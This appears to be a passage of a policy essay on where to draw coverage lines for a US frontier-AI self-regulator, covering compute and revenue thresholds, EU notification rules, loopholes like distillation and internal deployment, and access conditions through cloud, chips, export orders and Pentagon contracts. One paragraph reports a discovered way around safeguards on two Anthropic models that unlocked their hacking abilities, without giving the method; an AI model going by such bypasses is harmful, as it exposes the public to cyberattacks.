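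Combining many tests into one score gives a steadier measure than any single test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for public benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. Anthropic has an internal version with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. An online note titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because so little connects the two sets of data. A law that required "a score above 150" would therefore also need to name the tests and who must run them.

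METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November that the skills models use in AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Once the leading models can do nearly everything in a test, the test can still show that they are above a fixed line, but it can no longer rank them. This is a bigger problem for Hassabis's changing frontier than for Google's danger level.

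Outside evaluators are also not always free to explain their results. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Protecting trade secrets this way may be reasonable in a voluntary review. If a test result decided whether a company had to join a self-regulator, though, the company could appeal, and the supervising agency and the court would both need to see the full evidence, even if the public could not.

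Testing every developer's models would be wasteful, because thousands of companies train models and nearly all of those models are harmless. A designer could require tests only for models trained with more than a fairly low amount of computation, then use the results to decide which developers have full duties. This would keep the early warning that computation provides without treating every large model as dangerous. It would still miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the line, so the agency would have to keep lowering the line as training methods improved.

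### Five invented developers

The five fictional developers below show how the rules differ. The small lab's figures follow from the efficiency estimate. If last year's best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixfold gain lets the lab match it with about 8 × 10²⁴.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Of which training | Capability of best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
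| Large lab | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion, all from AI | $12 billion | $2 billion | Among today's best |
| Efficient lab | 6 × 10²⁵ | $4 billion, all from AI | $3 billion | $600 million | Among today's best |
| Rich startup | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $20 million, all from AI | $2 billion | $500 million | Among today's best |
| Retailer | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $80 billion, $100 million from AI | $400 million | $200 million | Two years behind |
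| Small lab | 8 × 10²⁴ | $5 million, all from AI | $40 million | $15 million | Matches last year's best |

The next table applies each rule to them. Its last two rows are versions of a capability line, one for each of its two purposes. One covers whichever models are among the best today, and the other covers any model that matches last year's best, assuming that models became dangerous at that level.

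| Rule | Large lab | Efficient lab | Rich startup | Retailer | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ alone (SB 53 frontier developer, Google at first) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 large frontier developer | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| ARI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU presumption, 10²⁵ alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Among today's best | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
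| Matches last year's best | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

California's test for large developers does worst. It covers the retailer, whose model is out of date, but misses two of the three companies with the best models. The startup has too little revenue, and the efficient lab uses too little computation. Since a developer has to meet both conditions, adding the revenue test can only shrink the group that the computation test selects.

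Anthropic's rule covers exactly the companies with the best current models. It avoids the startup problem because a company can qualify through either revenue or research spending, and it excludes the retailer because only money connected with AI counts. But small changes to the invented figures would change which companies it covers. If the retailer earned $600 million from AI, the rule would cover it. And by next year, a company could reproduce the efficient lab's model with 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger the rule.

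The small lab is the most difficult case. Rules based on computation or revenue don't cover it, and whether they should depends on the purpose of the line. If last year's best models needed safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the small lab's model needs them too. But software companies have had a year to fix the flaws those models could find, so a model with the same hacking skill may do less damage now. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build, so a designer might raise the line for hacking skill over time but leave the line for biology where it is.

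A 20-person company could not run a safety programme like Google's, but a scheme could give it fewer duties. The scheme could require it to register, test for biological risk and report serious incidents, and require yearly audits and high fees only from large companies. California may go further in this direction. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), state recommendations in November proposed that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies. If every company had to meet a low minimum, the position of the line would matter less, but a self-regulator built for a dozen firms would struggle to supervise thousands.

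### Who should control the line

Earlier drafts of SB 53 let California's Attorney General change the law's definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists this among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with the increase in the revenue minimum from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

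Elected legislators are accountable for where they set the line, but they are slow. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. If the computation needed keeps falling sixfold a year, developers would by then need less than a fiftieth as much to match a model that was at the line in 2025. The EU lets the European Commission change the figure by regulation unless the Parliament or the member states object.

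Letting the industry set the line would be faster still, but established developers have too much to gain from moving it. Lowering it would impose costs on smaller rivals, and raising it could exempt their own efficient models. Under Google's plan, industry representatives would sit on the self-regulator's board, so if the self-regulator wrote the capability standard, companies would help decide whether their own next models counted as frontier.

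The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill shows why even a sensible proposal from a developer attracts suspicion. The company turned its June framework into legislative text and gave it to a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed this in a statement (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). After the draft leaked in October, Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

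The June framework would not do that at first, since it would cover only developers that have a large model and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Sacks's case is stronger in the long run, because the framework adjusts the revenue minimum for inflation but not for growth in the AI market, and $500 million may one day be an ordinary amount for a software company to earn from AI. But a line at 10²⁵ would cover many of Anthropic's own models that a line at 10²⁶ would leave out, so the proposal is not simply an attack on smaller competitors.

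Anthropic also knew in June how little computation its models had used, which most people debating the proposal did not learn until December. Other developers presumably have similar private knowledge. Whoever controls the line therefore needs the power to collect computation totals, spending and test results from developers on both sides of it. Without those figures, the agency would have to rely on outside estimates or on what the companies chose to tell it.

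The supervising agency is the best candidate to set the line, as Thomas proposed in July. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and ARI proposes that the regulator review them on a fixed cycle. With yearly reviews, the computation needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of six between decisions. With two reviews a year, it could fall by a factor of about two and a half. Companies could submit evidence and comments, as they do on NERC's registry criteria, but they would not vote.

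If an agency controls the line, a president who can dismiss the agency's head could press for one that covers a disfavoured company and spares a friendly one. Congress could limit this risk by stating in the statute which dangers the line is meant to address, setting upper and lower bounds for the numbers, and requiring the agency to publish its reasons and treat models of equal capability alike. Developers could then challenge a decision in court. Congress should also decide what happens if the agency misses a review. The computation line could fall automatically in step with a published estimate of efficiency gains, down to a minimum that only Congress could change, so that the agency could not exempt more and more developers by doing nothing.

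## Dealing with new entrants and with firms that stay below the line

A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A startup can therefore go from exempt to covered within a month, and a developer that wants to stay exempt can plan its training to finish just below the line. A self-regulator needs to decide when a newcomer's duties begin and how to bind a firm that arranges its training to stay below the line while its models are as capable as anyone's.

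### When duties begin

Duties can begin at any of four moments, and each leaves something out:

| Duties begin | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Planned runs above the line, while there is still time to ask about security | Strong models from small runs, and runs that grow beyond the plan |
| When the computation crosses the line | Runs that grew, including through later fine-tuning | Anything that goes wrong earlier in the run |
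| Before the developer's own staff use the model | Models that the developer never sells | Experiments that the developer does not regard as "use" |
| Before release | Every model that reaches the public, however it was trained | Theft, accidents and internal use before release |

US state laws give a developer its legal status early, as California does when training starts, but delay important duties. New York's amended RAISE Act also counts computing power that a developer "intends to use", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. But the transparency report is due only before or at release (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute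 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A startup that is not yet "large" does not have to file one, so the state may not know about it in advance.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies as "large" to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A developer with a 29-day training run could finish its first frontier model and use it for two months before it had to publish a framework. The bill also counts a developer as large only if its corporate group took in more than $50 million over the previous three years, so a rich startup with no product might never face the deadline. However, the bill checks a developer's size on the first day of every month, which is worth copying, whereas California waits for the calendar year to end.

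It makes sense to spread the duties over a model's development. A developer could give notice before training, protect the model's parameters from theft once training starts, test for dangerous capabilities before its staff use the model, and publish the results at release.

### The EU's notification rule

The EU has the most detailed notice duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the line of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this should work. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

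A developer should estimate its total computation before it starts the main training run, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above the line, it sends the Commission the figure and explains the calculation. If the estimate is below, it has to keep watching the total. A developer that plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ operations need not notify anyone. If it later decides on extra reinforcement learning that would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, its two weeks to notify the Commission start when it can reasonably foresee crossing the line.

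The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. This tolerance is sensible for a forecast, but a developer near the line will be tempted to choose assumptions that keep its estimate below the line.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides, so filing a weak objection doesn't delay them. It cannot win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as part of what the law requires of a dangerous model. This seems right, since a developer could otherwise earn an exemption and then drop the safeguards.

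If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. The duties then apply from the day the model crossed the line, whereas NERC forgives violations from before registration. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rule with penalties only since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained enforcement powers (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

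A developer that has given notice does not need permission to carry on training. The rule applies to models intended for the European market, so it may not cover one that a company builds only for its own use.

### Provisional membership

A self-regulator could treat a notice like the EU's as provisional enrollment, making the developer a member automatically on the day it gave notice. If the developer had to apply and wait, it could finish training long before it was admitted, since FINRA's usual maximum of 180 days for an application is about six times as long as the training run described above. Automatic entry would also prevent rivals from using the admission procedure to delay a newcomer.

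A provisional member would have a few duties, such as securing its model and reporting serious incidents. It would pay a small fee and could ask the self-regulator's staff for help with testing. Full duties would begin when it first used the model internally or released it, whichever came first. If the training run failed, or tests showed that the model was well behind the frontier, the membership would lapse.

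It is harder to decide whether provisional members should vote. Thomas wants the coverage criteria to include startups that are developing new models, partly so that their interests are represented. A startup that has only announced a training run has an interest in the rules, but if an announcement were enough to get a vote, the system would be easy to abuse. A right to see and comment on draft rules would be enough until the run is finished.

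### How firms in other industries behave near a limit

Notice duties depend on firms admitting that they are about to cross the line. Experience elsewhere suggests that some will arrange not to.

French firms take on extra duties at 50 employees, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms spiked just below 50 employees and dropped sharply at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

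Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared the figures firms had declared with payroll records and found much less clustering in the records. Many firms that declared 49 employees apparently had more. An AI scheme that relies on developers' own totals could have the same problem, because reporting a false figure is easier than training a smaller model.

American banks had similar reasons to stay small after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set regulatory lines at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. A cap on debit-card fees for banks above $10 billion cut their average fee from about 44 cents a transaction to about 24. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, estimates the cost of the rules from the bunching of banks below the lines. The estimated cost was substantial but well below what banks had reported. AI developers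 may also exaggerate the cost of joining a self-regulator and still make an effort to avoid joining.

A bank has to sacrifice growth to stay below the line, but an AI developer may sacrifice less. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer that wanted the results of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could wait about five weeks and get them with 10²⁶ operations.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer has done this to escape a law. The closest evidence is Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations. But better methods save money whatever the law requires, and Anthropic had proposed a line ten times lower, so it was probably not trying to stay below the existing one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. The likely motive was to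 build a good model cheaply, since no American coverage line applied to DeepSeek.

The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that developers behave well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent way to check reported computation or find undisclosed training runs. Researchers could detect clustering below the line among French firms and American banks because there were so many of them. A dozen AI developers are too few to show such a pattern, so an agency would need logs and internal planning documents.

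### Ways to stay below the line, and the cost of closing them

A developer could stay below the line by dividing its revenue or its training runs among several companies. The usual remedy is to count the whole corporate group together, as California does for revenue. Its definition of an affiliate, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers anyone controlling, controlled by or under common control with the developer. Lawyers have long experience with tests of control, so this approach adds little uncertainty, but the definition still needs careful drafting. Read literally, the House bill's definition covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", which could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

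A test of control also misses cases where independent companies train the same model in turn. One company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and sell it to another, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. New York counts the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A court could read that as including the seller's computation or leaving it out. A statute should explicitly count all earlier computation used to train a model toward the new owner's total.

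**Building on another company's model.** If developers who modify a model must count all the computation used to train the original, anyone who makes a small change to a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone by the end of 2024. The rule therefore needs to exempt changes below a minimum size.

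The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the change took more than a third as much computation as training the original. If the original was above the EU's line, the modified model is presumed to be among the most capable too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal line instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model in the EU's top category.

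This can produce strange results. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company could add almost 2 × 10²⁵ without meeting the test, though it would be covered if it used half that much to train its own model. A company that did not know the original figure would reach the limit at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission can still depart from the one-third threshold, because it is only an indication of whether the model has changed significantly.

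*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. The figure comes from research finding that a language model's test error is roughly inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.15. A 2% fall in error, about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance, therefore takes 14.4% more computation. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%, so the rule would not affect hobbyists and small firms. But the paper also cites a method that greatly improved a model's performance with between 0.1% and 1% extra computation. The 15% threshold would miss such an improvement, and an agency would have to test the modified model to detect it.

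**Training on a stronger model's outputs.** In distillation, a smaller model learns from examples that a larger one generates. In one set of experiments that the same paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60% less computation. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations using 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's line.

The Commission closes part of this gap. A developer has to count the computation used to generate private training data, including examples it threw away, but not the computation used to train the teacher or to generate publicly available data. New York's RAISE Act, as originally signed, went further. It covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026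 amendment replaced that whole part of the law, and the new definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation.

New York's original clause would have been hard for honest developers to apply. Text written by AI models is all over the internet, and a developer may not know which model wrote it or how much computation that model took. A clause limited to deliberate, large-scale use of one identified model would be clearer, but easier to avoid by using several models. Anthropic proposes that developers tell the government and one another about attempts to distil their models. These reports would give an agency leads, but they would come from the accused firm's competitors.

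The problem is easier if the developer trained the teacher itself. A self-regulator that bases membership on the largest model a firm has ever trained would cover the developer because of the teacher, even if the developer sold only the student.

**Moving computation out of training.** Many models give better answers if they spend longer working on them, so a developer can train a smaller model and use more computation each time it answers a question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds do not count this extra computation. Adding it to the training total would be unworkable, because it depends on how many customers the model has and what they ask. An agency could instead test the model with as much working time as a determined user could afford, and base coverage on the results. The developer would then be less sure before training whether it would be covered, since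 it might not know how much the model would gain from extra time.

**Never releasing the model.** A developer could keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, such as permission to change a company's code or start training runs. Outsiders can't see how these models are used unless the company tells them. Kwon and Casper found that one federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no means of enforcement against a model used only inside the company. California's law addresses internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

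Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Whether the EU's law covers other internal use is still unsettled, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Thomas would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's staff used them. That would close the gap, but a laboratory changes its models constantly and needs to know which versions to test. The duty to test could start when a model first gets permission to alter the company's software or launch training runs, because the company can record those events.

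### Designation and anti-avoidance clauses

No list of loopholes will be complete, so a scheme also needs the power to cover firms that the ordinary test misses. The EU and Thomas base this power on different things.

The European Commission can designate a model below the line, whatever the developer's motives, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

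Thomas would designate entrants case by case if they were "plainly structured to evade the rules". This is more reassuring to an honest small developer, but the agency would have to show why a company had organised itself in a certain way. A developer accused of keeping its training run small could answer that smaller runs are cheaper, and it would usually be right. This power would therefore miss some of the developers that matter most, those that get dangerous capabilities from little computation without trying to evade the rules.

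The EU's test suits AI better, but because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, it might miss a small lab whose model matches last year's best. Designation should therefore also be available when a model reaches a fixed level of danger that the agency has published.

This matters even more if an agency cannot lower the line. Obernolte's bill requires a Commerce Department official to consider efficiency gains when setting the thresholds, but allows the official only to raise them.

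An anti-avoidance clause would still be useful against sham arrangements. There is a precedent in American tax law, which since 2010 has required by statute that certain transactions change a taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way and have a substantial purpose apart from saving tax. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that sold a half-trained model to a friendly company and bought it back after further training would still be covered. The rule would not treat it as avoidance if a developer used less computation because it had found a better method.

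Designations and anti-avoidance clauses both make it harder for a developer to know whether it will be covered. The supervising agency could reduce this uncertainty by giving advance rulings. A developer would describe its plans in confidence, and the agency would have 30 days to say whether the scheme would cover it. The ruling would protect the developer for a year, provided its description was true and its model was not much more capable than it had predicted.

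## Using cloud computing, chips and government contracts to bring in holdouts

A developer that clearly meets the coverage test can still refuse to comply, and a rich one can pay its fines and carry on. An access condition gives developers a stronger reason to comply by making an input, a contract or a market available only to firms that follow the self-regulator's rules. Nuclear operators face a similar condition because they depend on an insurer that can refuse to cover them. AI developers all need computing power, and many also want US government contracts.

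### Renting computation

The closest the United States has come to a rule about who may rent computing power is a proposal that covered only foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published it as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was based on the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which responded to foreign hackers' use of American cloud services.

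A Commerce Department proposal would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The duty would have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and the government would have learned when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that officials would have reviewed each provider's checks. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that BIS could then have restricted access to cloud services by banning or setting conditions on dealings with a particular foreign customer or a whole country.

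BIS appears never to have finalized the rule. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. The part about AI training came from a 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Even a finished rule would not have helped with an American holdout, because the 2021 order relies on emergency economic powers that Congress wrote for dealings with foreigners. Congress would have to pass a new law to make cloud providers turn away an American developer. A legal duty would also be safer for the providers, who would risk an antitrust suit if they agreed among themselves to refuse a developer.

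Such a law could require a provider to check that a customer is on the AI register before selling it more than a set amount of computation. Depending on the amount, a developer could avoid the check by splitting its purchases among providers. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If each provider had to check only customers that used more than 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, a developer could rent just under 10 million from each of seven providers. Training one model across seven companies' data centres is difficult, but generating training data or running reinforcement learning that way is much easier. Providers would therefore have to report large customers to an agency that could add up the totals.

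A bigger weakness is that the developers most likely to hold out do not rent much. The companies' own announcements up to late 2025 give a rough picture:

| Developer | Where its computation comes from | Effect of a cloud condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented, with commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft and $38 billion to Amazon | Severe |
| Anthropic | Mostly rented, with $30 billion committed to Microsoft and access to as many as a million Google chips | Severe |
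| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, plus a $14 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave | Slight |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centres in and around Memphis | Slight |
| Google | Its own data centres and its own chips | Almost none |

A cloud condition would thus put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which need it least because they have already joined nearly every safety body. It would barely affect Meta and xAI, which have joined fewer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also be deciding whether to serve developers that compete with them. The condition would work better on startups, which nearly always rent computing power, and could bring them in before their first large training run.

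Congress could close the gap by applying the duty to anyone who runs a large cluster of AI chips, including for their own use. That would be closer to licensing data centres than to regulating cloud sales. NERC's planned register of data centres would help locate some of these sites, but not all. A cluster of 25,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months, yet it draws roughly 35 megawatts with cooling, which is below NERC's proposed minimum of 50.

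### A levy on computation

Under Thomas's July plan, cloud companies would fund the self-regulator through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would therefore also raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American infrastructure, and no single developer could threaten the budget by withholding its fees. A statute would set a minimum and maximum for the levy as a share of compute spending.

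Thomas does not give a rate, but even a low one could raise a useful sum. At 0.1%, a developer that spent $10 billion a year on computation would contribute $10 million. A single run of 10²⁶ operations, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost its developer an extra $140,000. No developer would join a self-regulator to avoid that, and under this plan members would pay it too. The levy would therefore make holdouts help fund the scheme, but it would not make them comply with it.

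Congress could turn the levy into an access condition by charging non-members more, much like NASD's discount for members. A 10% surcharge would add $14 million to the cost of the same training run. That might persuade a startup to join, but a company with billions to spend could pay it and stay out.

The levy would also have to cover developers that own their chips. A charge on cloud sales alone would favour companies such as Google, which trains Gemini on its own chips, and these are the same companies that a cloud condition misses. A charge per chip-hour would treat owners and renters alike, and its records would give the self-regulator a second way to check how much computation each developer had used.

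### Selling chips

A condition on chip sales could affect Meta and xAI, which buy large numbers of chips from Nvidia. Sellers would check that a buyer was on the register before shipping more than a certain number of chips. Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than provide cloud computing, so an agency would have fewer companies to supervise, although it would also have to watch resellers.

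The government already controls chip sales abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped the number of chips that American companies could export to many countries. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, though the law firm Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. BIS has also sent Nvidia private letters requiring it to get licences to export particular products to China. None of this gives BIS power over a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Tennessee, so a condition on domestic sales would again need a statute.

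Officials can also use licences to bargain with companies. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. A domestic chip licence would invite similar deals unless the statute limited what officials could ask for.

Chip conditions also work slowly against an established developer. A company that already owns 25,000 H100s can repeat the four-month run for years without buying another chip, so the conditions would affect it only when it wanted to expand or replace its hardware. Google would mostly escape them because it designs its own chips, unless the rule also covered the factories that make them.

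### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could stop a developer from selling a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could give users the models' full hacking abilities. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

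Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick let a group of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

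Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, so it was not a holdout. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that made such reviews voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. After the letter, developers had good reason to doubt that a review was really optional. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 later that month, it first limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without Commerce having to send it a letter.

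The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither clearly applies to a customer in Canada who types a question and receives an answer. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

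Commerce could reply that access lets some of the technology leak through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Export rules already let an American company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled engineer might work out the source code from it. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model's parameters, because the parameters are the technology itself. A narrower order on that ground could still seriously disrupt a lab with many foreign researchers, even if the lab had no product to sell.

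Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. If the withdrawal ends the case, it will remain unclear whether Commerce had this power. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating. Export-control law supports that advice, because it exempts many of Commerce's decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency. An unlawful order can therefore still work, since a company losing customers every day may not want to wait for a court ruling.

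Few developers could ignore such an order, because nearly all have foreign customers or staff. But the letter gave Anthropic no fixed standard to meet. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick explained the withdrawal by referring to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Another developer could not tell from this how to avoid a similar order. The head of BIS told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter or had been required to (S&P Global, 2026).

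Using the same power to enforce membership would be harder. Commerce could grant licences only to developers that had joined a self-regulator, but it would have to explain how joining reduced the risk of a model helping a foreign military. Developers may also be better prepared next time. Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to let it collect information about users' nationality, which might allow it to block foreigners without also blocking Americans.

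### Government contracts

A purchasing rule has a firmer legal basis, because the government can generally choose what it buys. Under Thomas's plan for starting without a statute, the self-regulator would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI. Once CAISI approved them, federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed the guidelines.

Checking compliance would be fairly simple. A developer would certify that it met the standard, and if it knowingly lied, it could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The rule could also cover contractors that build someone else's model into a product for the government. But a president can't require everything this way. Federal appeals courts blocked much of President Biden's 2021 order that contractors vaccinate their staff, because they doubted that procurement law authorized it. A safety test for the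 model an agency is buying would be much easier to defend than a rule about everything its developer does.

Current federal purchasing rules mostly serve other purposes. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's AI services contracts allow "any lawful use", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). As of June, the government was also proposing contract terms that would give it similar freedom to use all the AI tools it buys.

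These terms could conflict with a self-regulator's rules. A developer that followed a rule against selling models for autonomous weapons would lose the contract, because the rule would restrict how the Pentagon could use them. Rules requiring developers to test for biological risk or protect their models from theft would not restrict the Pentagon's use. For government purchasing to support the self-regulator, either the self-regulator's standards will have to avoid restricting lawful government uses, or Congress will have to say which rule prevails.

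The pressure also depends on how much a developer sells to the government. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling at about the same time. These sums are small for these companies. A startup with no product has no federal sales to lose, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

Sales to other government contractors matter more. Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least 20 times the average yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure, but the government did not rebut it. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about the government's actions.

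### When the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic

The government had threatened Anthropic with that loss to make it drop safeguards. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the threat to use the Act implied that Claude was essential to national security.

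Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation within a week. A day later, the official negotiating with Anthropic emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The designation relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One statute addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage national security systems. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on that designation and on the wider bans. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand.

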